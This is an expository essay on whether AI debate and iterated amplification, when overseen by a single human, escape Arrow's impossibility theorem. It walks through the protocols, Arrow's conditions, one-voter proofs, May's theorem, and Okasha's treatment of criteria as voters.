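# Whether AI debate and amplification with a single human overseer escape Arrow's impossibility theorem

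## Debate, amplification and Arrow's theorem

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give AI systems accurate training signals on tasks too hard for a person to check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a human answers a hard question by splitting it among copies of a model, and the next version of the model is trained on the results. Descriptions of both methods usually include only one human overseer.

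Arrow's theorem comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no procedure can combine several people's rankings into one group ranking while meeting five modest-looking conditions. In debate and amplification, the overseer is the human, or the model standing in for one, whose verdicts supply the training signal. Whether a scheme with a single overseer escapes the theorem depends on how many separate inputs feed the overseer's verdicts, even though a scheme that answers to one person seems to have nothing to combine. Counting those inputs requires the details of both protocols and the exact terms of the theorem.

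### One round of debate

A person may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one just by looking at it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose to get round this with a game:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
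5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

At step 4, a human judges the debate using a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The debate follows only one line through a very large tree of possible arguments. The hope is that skilled opponents will pick the line that matters most, so that it is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on the claim that lying in debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a matter for experiment.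 They also note that if the judge can rank any pair of destinations, two rounds are enough to find the best one, because a debater who opens with a worse destination loses to a rival who names a better one.

The judge's verdict is also the training signal. The same network can play both sides, as in the self-play that produced strong Go programs, and over many games it learns to make the statements that win. Judging takes a lot of human time, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the verdicts and using this reward predictor to decide most debates. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

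The theoretical case for debate replaces the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice wins on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, she can choose an opening statement and answer whatever Bob replies at each turn so that H eventually rules in her favour. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer reaches NP, which is believed to be a smaller class. This model idealizes the human judge as a single function H that never makes a mistake.

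Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen bright pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. They then had an honest debater and a lying one each commit to a digit and take turns revealing pixels, three apiece. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead of six, the figures were 48.2% without debate and 85.2% with it. The result supports debate in a setting where debaters can choose which evidence to show but cannot falsify it. It does not show how well people would judge arguments in ordinary language.

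The roles in debate have barely changed since. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls debate one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight and describes it as two AI systems arguing while a human judges. In practice, the judge is often a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, trains strong language models on the verdicts of a weaker one whose weights stay frozen.

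### One round of iterated amplification

Unlike debate, amplification involves no contest. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert H and a model X that at first answers at random. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes the team of H and several copies of X, where a copy is one run of the model.

In each round, H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁ whose answer would help. A copy of X gives the answer A₁. H repeats this for a fixed number k of subquestions, then writes a final answer A. The researchers store the full record (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).

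A second model, the human predictor, learns from these records to imitate how H chose subquestions and turned the subanswers into an answer. The predictor then takes over H's role and, together with copies of X, answers many new questions. X trains on these question-answer pairs, learning to produce in one step what the team needed several steps to work out. The improved X joins the team for harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In the actual implementation, these processes run at the same time. If all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

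The human's judgment enters through the choice of subquestions and the combination of subanswers, and values enter mostly through the combination. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Copies of X can report on the usefulness, cost and risks of each design, but someone has to decide how to weigh usefulness against cost and which risks are acceptable. The only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how H combines the subanswers, and X is supposed to learn that standard along with the task.

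Christiano and colleagues argue that coordinating copies should be easier than coordinating people, partly because the copies are all trained only to solve the problem they receive. The person in charge therefore need not manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". The paper's experiments did not test this expectation about trained models. They covered five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, and a hand-written program stood in for the human. The model trained by amplification learned these tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that splits up questions, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting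 real tasks.

A later survey of safety proposals, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). The survey adds that an actual human need not be present every time.

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they match the two to equivalent definitions of PSPACE, debate to one based on games and amplification to one based on recursion. The two methods differ in who answers the subquestions, which matters when counting inputs. In amplification, independent copies answer them and a human merges the results. In debate, a debater answers them while defending a position, and the judge only has to name a winner.

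### The Condorcet cycle

The trouble with combining rankings shows up with just three people and three options. Suppose they rank options A, B and C as follows.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If the three people vote on one pair at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, because persons 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C, because persons 1 and 2 prefer B. If the group's preferences formed a ranking, A would then have to beat C, but C wins because persons 2 and 3 prefer it. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person has a consistent ranking.

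The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. It means that the outcome can depend on the order of the votes, even if nobody changes their mind. If the group starts with A against B and the winner then meets C, the final choice is C. If it starts with B against C and the winner then meets A, the final choice is A. If it starts with C against A and the winner then meets B, the final choice is B.

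### Arrow's conditions and the theorem

Condorcet had found a fault in one voting method. Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. He listed the conditions a good method should meet, then looked for methods that met them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the now standard version.

Let X be the set of options and let the people be numbered 1 to n. Each person i has a weak ordering Rᵢ of X, which is a ranking that may contain ties. The ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive, meaning that whenever x ranks level with or above y, and y ranks level with or above z, x also ranks level with or above z. x Pᵢ y means that person i strictly prefers x to y. A profile is a list (R₁, …, Rₙ) with one ranking per person. An aggregation rule f turns each profile into a group preference R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ), and x P y means that the group strictly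 prefers x to y. Arrow places five conditions on f.

| Condition | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule can handle any combination of rankings. | f is defined for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of weak orderings of X. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) is a weak ordering of X for every profile in the domain. |
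| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of two options depends on how people order those two and on no other preferences. | If Rᵢ and R*ᵢ agree on {x, y} for every i, then f(R₁, …, Rₙ) and f(R*₁, …, R*ₙ) agree on {x, y}. |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer. | There is no j such that x Pⱼ y implies x P y for all x and y and every profile in the domain. |

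The theorem is that if X contains at least three options and n is at least 2, no rule f satisfies all five conditions. Equivalently, any rule that satisfies the first four has a dictator.

Familiar voting methods each fail at least one of Arrow's conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, always yields a ranking but fails independence. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates ABCD and two others rank them BACD. Points run from four for first place down to one for last, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still orders A and B as before.

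Independence means that f splits into separate functions, one for each pair of options, and each function uses only the preferences about its own pair. Nothing then keeps the verdict on A and B consistent with the verdicts on B and C and on C and A. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any rule meeting all the conditions except social ordering produces, for some profile, a cycle running through every option, so the group's preferences do not single out a best option.

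Both size assumptions matter. With two options and at least three voters, majority voting satisfies all the conditions, because a cycle needs at least three options. If there is only one person, the rule that copies their ranking makes them a dictator by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem explicitly states only the assumption about the number of options, while its *Social Choice Theory* entry refers to "two or more individuals over three or more alternatives".

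A third assumption, built into the set-up, is that the rankings are ordinal, meaning that they give the order of the options but not how far apart they are. Arrow thought that comparing the strength of one person's preferences with another's made no sense. The economist Amartya Sen later extended the framework to cardinal information, which includes how far apart the options are, and found that it removes the impossibility only if the strengths of preferences can also be compared between people.

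"Dictator" is a technical word here, and a dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a committee member who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig is always on the winning side and so counts as a dictator, though he only ever follows. (The example works because his habit rules out some profiles, so the domain is no longer unrestricted.)

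### Why the proposals speak of one person

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the clearest reason for the focus on a single human. They write mainly about alignment to one person's values because that problem is already hard, and they add that the group case also matters. They are choosing what to work on first and do not claim to have escaped Arrow's theorem. The argument that a single overseer lets debate or amplification escape the theorem is a reconstruction from the protocols' design on paper.

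In their essay, Irving and Askell also take differences between groups into account in their rough definition of human values, and they expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even after ideal reflection. When the answer to a question depends on such a disagreement, they suggest that an AI system could choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or hold off and leave the matter to further human deliberation. This avoids having to rank the options in some cases, but they accept that a driver whose brakes have failed must still swerve one way or the other.

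A system with a single overseer could still have to combine several inputs, in three places. First, there may be many raters. Irving and Askell cannot rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people to answer questions and judge debates, and Irving and colleagues had already suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges to reduce bias. If a reward predictor learns from many people's verdicts, the training process combines those verdicts into a single "judge". Second, amplification relies on many runs of a model, each of which may be given a different part of the problem, and someone or something has to combine their outputs. Third, one judge may rank the same options differently by different criteria, such as the cost, usefulness and risk of transit systems.

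## Formal analysis: Arrow's theorem when there is only one voter

Suppose one person judges every debate, or merges every set of subanswers, and nobody else's opinion affects the training signal. In Arrow's framework, there is then one voter, so a profile is a single ranking R₁, and the aggregation rule f turns it into an output ranking R. The claimed escape from Arrow's theorem is that f can meet every condition worth meeting because it has no other rankings to combine with R₁.

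### The one-voter proof

The claim follows from the definitions. Let f copy the judge's ranking, so that f(R₁) = R₁.

- Unrestricted domain holds, because f can copy any weak ordering of the options. With three options there are 13 of these, counting ties.
- Social ordering holds, because the output is the judge's own ranking.
- Weak Pareto holds, because "everyone prefers x to y" now means only that the judge does, and the output agrees.
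- Independence holds, because if two rankings agree on x and y, so do their copies.
- Non-dictatorship fails, because the judge's strict preferences always become the output's.

With one person, weak Pareto requires that if x P₁ y, then x P y. This is also the definition of a dictator, so any rule that satisfies weak Pareto has one, however many options there are. Strictly speaking, Arrow's five conditions are therefore still incompatible for a single voter. But non-dictatorship, the only condition that fails, exists to protect other people from always losing to the same person, and here there are no other people.

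Weak Pareto constrains the output only when the judge strictly prefers one answer to another. When the judge is indifferent between two answers, another rule may settle the order, such as preferring the shorter answer. If that rule itself ranks the answers, the output is still a ranking. Tossing a separate fair coin for each pair can fail to produce a ranking. If the judge is indifferent among three answers, two of the eight equally likely results are cycles. This matters for debate, where the judge has to name a winner even when both answers seem equally good.

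*Arrow impossibility theorem*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, notes that a dictator trivially produces transitive outcomes, and attributes the difficulty with two or more voters to independence, which requires each pair of options to be settled separately. With one voter, the results for the pairs are consistent because they all come from the same ranking. Adding a second voter can make them inconsistent. Suppose one person ranks the options CAB, another ranks them BCA, and they vote on each pair. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. No ranking fits those three results, because the two ties would put A level with C.

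### What the proof assumes about the judge

The proof assumes that the judge has a complete and transitive ranking, that the ranking stays fixed, and that every verdict in the procedure comes from it.

If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the copying rule reproduces the cycle. Arrow first defended requiring a social ordering by saying that collective preferences should "reflect rational choice-making". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this attributed a property of individuals to groups. That objection does not apply to a group of one, but only if that person does choose rationally.

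Requiring a judge's pairwise verdicts to form a ranking is demanding. Leaving ties aside, there are eight ways to decide the three pairs among three options, and six of them form a ranking. With four options, 24 of 64 do. With ten options, there are 45 pairs, and only about one in ten million patterns of verdicts forms a ranking. These figures show how much consistency the proof assumes, but not how often a real judge is inconsistent, because people do not judge at random.

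The overseer's ranking must also be complete. If the overseer cannot compare two options, which is different from judging them equally good, copying the ranking leaves that pair unranked. A social ordering must rank every pair, even if only as a tie.

A change of mind can create a cycle even if the judge is consistent at every moment. Suppose the judge ranks the options ABC on Monday, and so picks A over B and B over C. By Tuesday the ranking has changed to CAB, so the judge picks C over A, which completes the cycle.

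A second source of verdicts, such as another rater or an imperfect reward predictor, can have the same effect, because f then has two sources to combine.

### Mishra's argument from many raters to one

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) instead starts with several raters and arrives at a single overseer. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Each rater ranks stretches of conversation, and a voting rule combines the rankings. By Arrow's theorem, a rule that is transitive and satisfies Pareto and independence must give all decision-making authority to one rater.

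Mishra presents this as an obstacle to training AI democratically. The paper recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for specific groups of users instead of for everyone. It does not discuss debate or amplification, but its argument can be adapted into a case for a single overseer, because one person has to decide if a developer insists on all of Arrow's other conditions.

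Developers need not insist on all of Arrow's conditions. Almost all familiar voting methods for three or more options violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and ordinary feedback training appears to do so too. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) present a proof that the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, where a response's score is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give every response its own score. Under those assumptions, pooled training gives no rater all the authority, but the order of two responses can depend on which other responses are in the comparison.

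Voting theory may also not fit this case well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls Arrow-style results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for feedback training. Candidates in an election are separate and fixed, whereas a model's possible outputs form a vast structured space and the model changes as data come in. These differences weaken the inference that one rater must take over, but they do not affect the one-voter proof, because copying the voter's ranking works for any set of options.

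### Coherence and legitimacy

The one-voter proof addresses only whether an output is coherent, not whether one person ought to decide it. Arrow's framework starts from a fixed list of people, so a developer who lists only one person has excluded everyone else before any of the conditions apply.

Non-dictatorship is a weak test of legitimacy. Mishra points out that a rule giving all the power to two raters would pass it and still be undemocratic.

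This suggests an objection, which is again a reconstruction, that the single-overseer scheme accepts a dictator in Arrow's sense rather than avoiding one. Suppose a system's behaviour affects a thousand people and follows the ranking R₁ of one of them, the overseer. As a function of all their preferences, the rule is f(R₁, …, R₁₀₀₀) = R₁, which is the standard example of a dictatorship. Nobody regards appointing a dictator as a solution to Arrow's problem, because that option was always available.

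A theorem by Amartya Sen, which Mishra also applies to feedback training, makes the objection more specific. Sen proved that no rule with an unrestricted domain can satisfy the Pareto condition and also give at least two people the final say on some private matter of their own. A single overseer avoids this conflict only because nobody else's private matters count.

The natural reply is that a tool may properly serve one principal, meaning the person on whose behalf it acts. Someone who tells an assistant how to arrange a diary does not owe the neighbours a vote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives this reply some support, though the paper is about the people who label training data and not about debate judges. It distinguishes three roles for them:

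| Role | What the labeller's judgment does |
|---|---|
| Extension | It stands in for what the designers would have said. |
| Evidence | It gives information about a fact or about a community's views. |
| Authority | It helps settle the matter because of whom the labeller represents. |

A single overseer fits the extension role best. Coyne gives two reasons in favour of that role. Developers have property rights and a reputation at stake in how their models talk, and concentrating control makes it clear who is responsible for harm. Coyne sees no moral need for developers to consult anyone else on whether a model should sound excited or neutral.

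But Coyne also warns that the extension role risks elitism and paternalism, and finds it implausible that a lone labeller has authority just by being a labeller. A randomly chosen, representative group has a better claim. On politically controversial questions, Coyne says developers should seek binding input from the wider community. The reply therefore works well when the consequences fall mainly on the principal, but badly for a general-purpose model whose many users did not choose its overseer.

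If each user had a model trained only on their own judgments, each would be the dictator of their own tool. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that approximate this by treating each user as having a separate reward function. But one user supplies too few comparisons to train a model, so the methods place all users in a shared space and estimate each one's position from a handful of choices. Other people's judgments therefore help determine what the system takes a user's ranking to be, and the assumption that every verdict comes from one person fails here too.

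### A choice between two answers

A debate between two answers falls short of the three options that Arrow's theorem needs, and for this case there is a positive result. Let each of n people vote 1 for one answer or −1 for the other. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May considered four conditions on a rule that turns the votes into a decision:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of votes.
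- Anonymity: swapping votes between people does not change the decision.
- Neutrality: if everybody switches sides, so does the decision.
- Positive responsiveness: extra votes for an answer never count against it, and they break a tie in its favour.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. With one voter, majority rule and the copying rule are the same function, f(v₁) = v₁. With more voters they differ, because copying one voter's choice is a dictatorship, which violates anonymity. A coherent result therefore doesn't require a dictator when there are only two answers. Three judges could settle a debate by majority vote, with each vote counting equally. Even a judge with cyclic preferences causes no problem in the two-answer case.

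When the question has a correct answer, the panel has a further advantage. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if voters are independent and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If three such judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A single overseer doesn't provide this gain, but neither would judges who share blind spots.

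Arrow's theorem does not apply here because there are only two options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for rules that only pick a winner, so leaving the other options unranked would not by itself avoid the impossibility.

### When the choices form a chain

Training involves many debates, and their verdicts have to be consistent with one another. Suppose there are several candidate answers and the judge sees two at a time. In 1973, the economist Charles Plott studied procedures of this kind, which split the options into smaller sets, choose from each set, and then choose among the winners. He called a procedure path independent if the final choice does not depend on how the options were split.

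A judge with a fixed, transitive ranking and no ties passes this test, because the judge's top answer wins in whatever set it starts in and wins again in the final. A judge whose verdicts cycle fails the test, and whoever arranges the comparisons then influences the answer, as the order of the votes decided the outcome in Condorcet's example.

May's theorem covers each verdict in the chain, because each is a choice between two options, but it doesn't cover how one verdict relates to the next, so the difficulty can return. A panel of consistent judges can also produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the chance of a cycle somewhere in the pool's preferences approaches one as the number of raters grows. How soon this matters depends on how varied the preferences are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia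 of Philosophy, cycles can become much rarer when preferences depart even slightly from the assumption that all combinations are equally likely.

A reward model does not remove the problem, because it gives each answer one number and so always produces a ranking. When the verdicts cycle, that ranking must contradict at least one of them.

### Whether one person is the easier case

Several authors treat a single human as the easier case, mostly without appealing to Arrow's theorem. Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), call aligning one AI system with one person "the first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent systems into society. They find it considerably less clear what alignment with several people should mean.

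*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) gives a reason based on incentives. In an assistance game, a robot acts for a human whose preferences it has to learn. With one human, the human and the robot are fully cooperative. With several, the robot cannot match everyone's preferences, and selfish participants complicate the learning. Under the copying rule, a single judge gains nothing by misreporting their ranking, because they already get that ranking as the output.

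Critch and Krueger nevertheless think that focusing only on one person can mislead. Once a powerful system works for one stakeholder, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups have reason to build their own. On this view, the one-voter case may not last long. Critch and Krueger also allow a well-organised institution to count as a single stakeholder, but leave open when this is justified. For the one-voter proof, it is justified only if the institution's verdicts form one stable ranking, and Arrow's theorem gives reason to doubt that a committee's verdicts will do so.

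Other authors doubt that one person has a ranking that an AI system could copy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees that assisting several people is "far less obvious" than assisting one, but denies that aligning a system with one person means matching that person's preferences.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley accepts that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, though not because they have a single overseer. He attributes the theorem to two constraints that such systems might lack: preferences cannot be compared between people, and people must have no incentive to misreport their preferences. He is right about comparability, but Arrow's presentation did not involve strategic voting.

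Eckersley is more worried about impossibility results that do not involve voters. In population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, philosophers have found sets of plausible principles that together rank outcomes in a cycle. Learning an objective from human feedback does not help if the result must be a complete ranking, and Eckersley expects the same tensions to appear when a human supervisor makes a series of pairwise choices. He proposes letting the system treat some outcomes as incomparable, and proves that breaking a cycle this way requires leaving at least two of its comparisons uncertain. This gives up completeness, which the one-voter proof assumes.

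## Philosophical argument: whether one person is already a group

The one-voter proof takes the judge's ranking as given. But a judge has to form that ranking, often by weighing criteria on which different answers do best. If each criterion counts as a voter, the judge has several rankings to combine, and Arrow's theorem may apply even to a single judge.

The idea is almost as old as the theorem. In 1954, Kenneth May, who had proved the result about majority rule, used Arrow's framework to explain why people's choices between pairs of options often form cycles in experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that people prefer whichever option is better on more criteria. When the criteria conflict, choosing this way can produce a cycle, just as a vote among people can.

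Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common view that individual choice is much simpler than collective choice. On that view, a person's choices reflect their values. If the choices also meet certain consistency axioms, the person can be described as maximising expected utility, on a scale that is fixed except for its zero and unit. Kavka argued by analogy that a person with conflicting criteria has the same kind of problem as a group whose members disagree. The axioms do not solve this problem, because they apply only to choices that are already consistent. The resulting scale measures the person's overall preferences but provides no method for forming them from separate criteria.

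### Three answers and three criteria

Suppose a judge scores three answers out of ten.

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Harmlessness | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Usefulness | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The judge ranks the answers ABC by accuracy, BCA by harmlessness and CAB by usefulness, the same three rankings as in Condorcet's example. If the judge prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria, A beats B on accuracy and usefulness, B beats C on accuracy and harmlessness, and C beats A on harmlessness and usefulness. The judge's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though there is only one judge and each criterion gives a consistent ranking.

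If each criterion ranked the three answers at random, without ties and independently of the others, this method would give a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 5.6%. Real criteria are not independent, and some relations between them rule out cycles. Suppose the answers differ only in how much detail they give. The short answer may be the least harmful, the medium one the most accurate and the long one the most useful. Each criterion then has a best level of detail, and answers get worse by that criterion as they move away from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always yields a ranking when an odd number of voters have preferences of this shape. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, which here is the medium answer.

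Three options fit on a line only if the middle one never ranks last on any criterion. Each answer in the table ranks last on one criterion, so the three answers do not fit on a line.

### Okasha's version of the theorem

The example shows that only one method of combining criteria fails. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) asked whether any method could do better, using the choice between scientific theories as his case. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had named five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Kuhn argued that they do not determine a single algorithm for choosing theories, because two reasonable scientists may weight them differently.

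Okasha treats each criterion as a voter and each theory as an option, and argues that Arrow's conditions are as reasonable for theories as for elections. Under weak Pareto, for instance, a theory that is better on every criterion ranks higher overall, and under non-dictatorship no criterion always overrides the rest. If he is right, there is no acceptable rule for ranking three or more theories, whereas Kuhn thought there were too many.

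Non-dictatorship is easier to give up for criteria than for people, because a criterion has no right to influence the result. A judge could always put accuracy first and use the other criteria only to break ties, and this rule meets all the remaining conditions. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge of a debate to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. This comes close to such a rule if the judge first discards false statements and then compares the rest for usefulness. Okasha's main objection to ranking theories this way is practical, since data contain noise and a theory that fits them slightly better may only be fitting the noise. Similarly, a judge who always puts accuracy first must prefer an answer with one fewer trivial error, even if it is far more dangerous.

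Another reply challenges the independence condition. In *Arrow’s theorem and theory choice* (2014), Rizza agrees with Okasha that Arrow's result comes from a problem with information, but denies that the problem lies in the rule's inputs. Gaertner and Wüthrich, in *Evaluating Competing Theories via a Common Language of Qualitative Verdicts* (2015), summarise his solution as having the rule use each criterion's whole sequence of three theories instead of splitting it into pairs.

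In the example, splitting the rankings into pairs loses the information that each criterion is consistent. Every pair of answers divides the criteria two to one, and the same counts would arise if two criteria were cyclic in one direction and the third in the other. In the whole rankings, each answer has one first, one second and one third place, so all three tie. That is a proper ranking, but it violates independence, because A beats B on two criteria out of three when C is absent but ties with B when C is present. This may be acceptable for a judge who sees all the serious answers together, but a debate judge usually sees only two.

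### Whether every combination of rankings can occur

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that unrestricted domain is the wrong condition for choosing theories. A voter could have had different preferences, but some criteria can rank a given set of theories in only one way. In an example from Okasha (2015), *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, if Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it must be, because a theory's simplicity is part of what makes it that theory. The ranking by accuracy could have been different, because the data could have favoured either theory. Susan Hurley made a similar point about moral values in 1985.

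This can shrink the domain considerably. Three criteria can rank three options in 13³ = 2,197 combinations, counting ties. If one criterion allows only a single ranking, 13² = 169 remain.

Okasha accepts the criticism but does not conclude that the threat is gone. Arrow's theorem also holds on many smaller domains, and Morreau himself writes that versions of it constrain theory choice to some extent. Okasha did not know whether an impossibility remains with only two criteria, one fixed and one free to vary. John Weymark had found part of the answer. If neither criterion allows ties, some rule meets Arrow's other conditions, but any three theories include at least one pair whose order depends on a single criterion.

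An AI judge's criteria are probably less rigid than simplicity. The wording of an answer is fixed, but its harmlessness depends on who reads it and its usefulness on what they need. A judge also evaluates new answers with every question. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) defends an unrestricted domain on the similar practical ground that scientists should be able to use the same rule for different theories and criteria. This argument departs from Arrow's framework, which holds the options fixed. Okasha and Morreau both reject the related idea of treating A and B as labels that stand for different options on different occasions.

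Morreau's argument therefore weakens the claim that every method must fail, but a judge's method can still produce a cycle on the answers at hand. A single set of rankings, such as the one in the table, is enough to cause one.

Some impossibility theorems also apply to a single set of rankings. They replace independence with a condition called neutrality, which requires the rule to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the criteria divide over them in the same way. A judge has good reason to reject neutrality. Suppose that in two comparisons the more useful answer is the less accurate one, but the error concerns the dose of a drug in the first and the release date of a film in the second. The criteria divide in the same way, but the judge should not have to treat the two comparisons alike.

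### Scores and exchange rates

The judge needs more than rankings to take account of how serious an error is. Adding the scores in the table gives 17 for A, 18 for B and 17 for C, so B wins. No cycle can arise, because each answer has one total and totals are ordered. But if the judge marks accuracy out of twenty instead of ten, the accuracy scores double, the totals become 26, 24 and 19, and A wins. The answers are the same, but a point of harmlessness is now worth less relative to accuracy.

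Cardinal scores alone do not remove the impossibility. Suppose the gaps between accuracy scores are meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Under independence, the rule can use only the scores of A and B to order those two answers. Their accuracy scores are 9 and 6, but a change of zero and unit can turn these into any two numbers in the same order, such as 100 and 1. The same is true of every other criterion, so the rule can rely only on which answer ranks higher on each one, which is the ordinal information Arrow started with. Okasha proves that the impossibility also remains for scores limited to the range from 0 to 1 if only their order is meaningful.

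One exception is a set of scales that each have a true zero, as length does. The judge can then multiply the scores, which gives 135 for A, 192 for B and 112 for C. Doubling the accuracy scores doubles all three products, so B still wins. The ranking depends on the ratios between scores. A's accuracy score is 50% higher than B's, but B's harmlessness score is 167% higher than A's. Okasha cites a proof by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark that scales of this kind avoid the impossibility if no score is negative. The method needs a true zero because moving the zero can change the winner. Adding 10 to every accuracy score changes the products to 285, 512 and 672, and C wins. It is hard to say what zero usefulness would be, let alone zero harmlessness.

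Okasha gives two examples of scientific methods that have the information they need. The first is Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. A theory with a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.2 scores 0.12 and ranks below one with 0.3 and 0.5, which scores 0.15. If the first theory's likelihood were 0.4, it would score 0.24 and rank higher, although the order on each criterion would be the same. The second is the Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models. It takes the logarithm of a model's likelihood and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters, which sets an explicit exchange rate between fit and simplicity. A parabola has three parameters and a straight line has two, so the parabola scores higher only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

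In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga (2015) replies that such cases cover only a small part of science. In the 1940s, biologists debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Okasha agrees that scientists can only rank theories by fruitfulness. Numerical measures can also depend on convention. Statisticians usually measure fit by squaring the errors, but they could raise them to the fourth power. Turning Kuhn's criteria into prior probabilities doesn't help either, because the procedure would itself have to combine several criteria and would face Arrow's theorem again.

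In his reply, Okasha corrects several technical errors in Stegenga's paper, including the claim that two criteria can be compared only if they share a scale. Percentage gains can be compared across separate scales if each has a true zero. Okasha sees little disagreement on Stegenga's main point, since his own claim was only that richer information is sometimes available. He thinks scientists may be able to choose rationally because many choices involve only two theories, some criteria supply more than rankings, and some combinations of rankings never occur.

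Stegenga's point about priors matters most for a judge of AI systems. Scoring an answer 9 for accuracy and 3 for harmlessness does not establish how much accuracy is worth how much harmlessness. This is less of a problem for purely factual questions, where every consideration bears on the probability that an answer is correct. That probability is not enough to rank answers when harm and usefulness also count.

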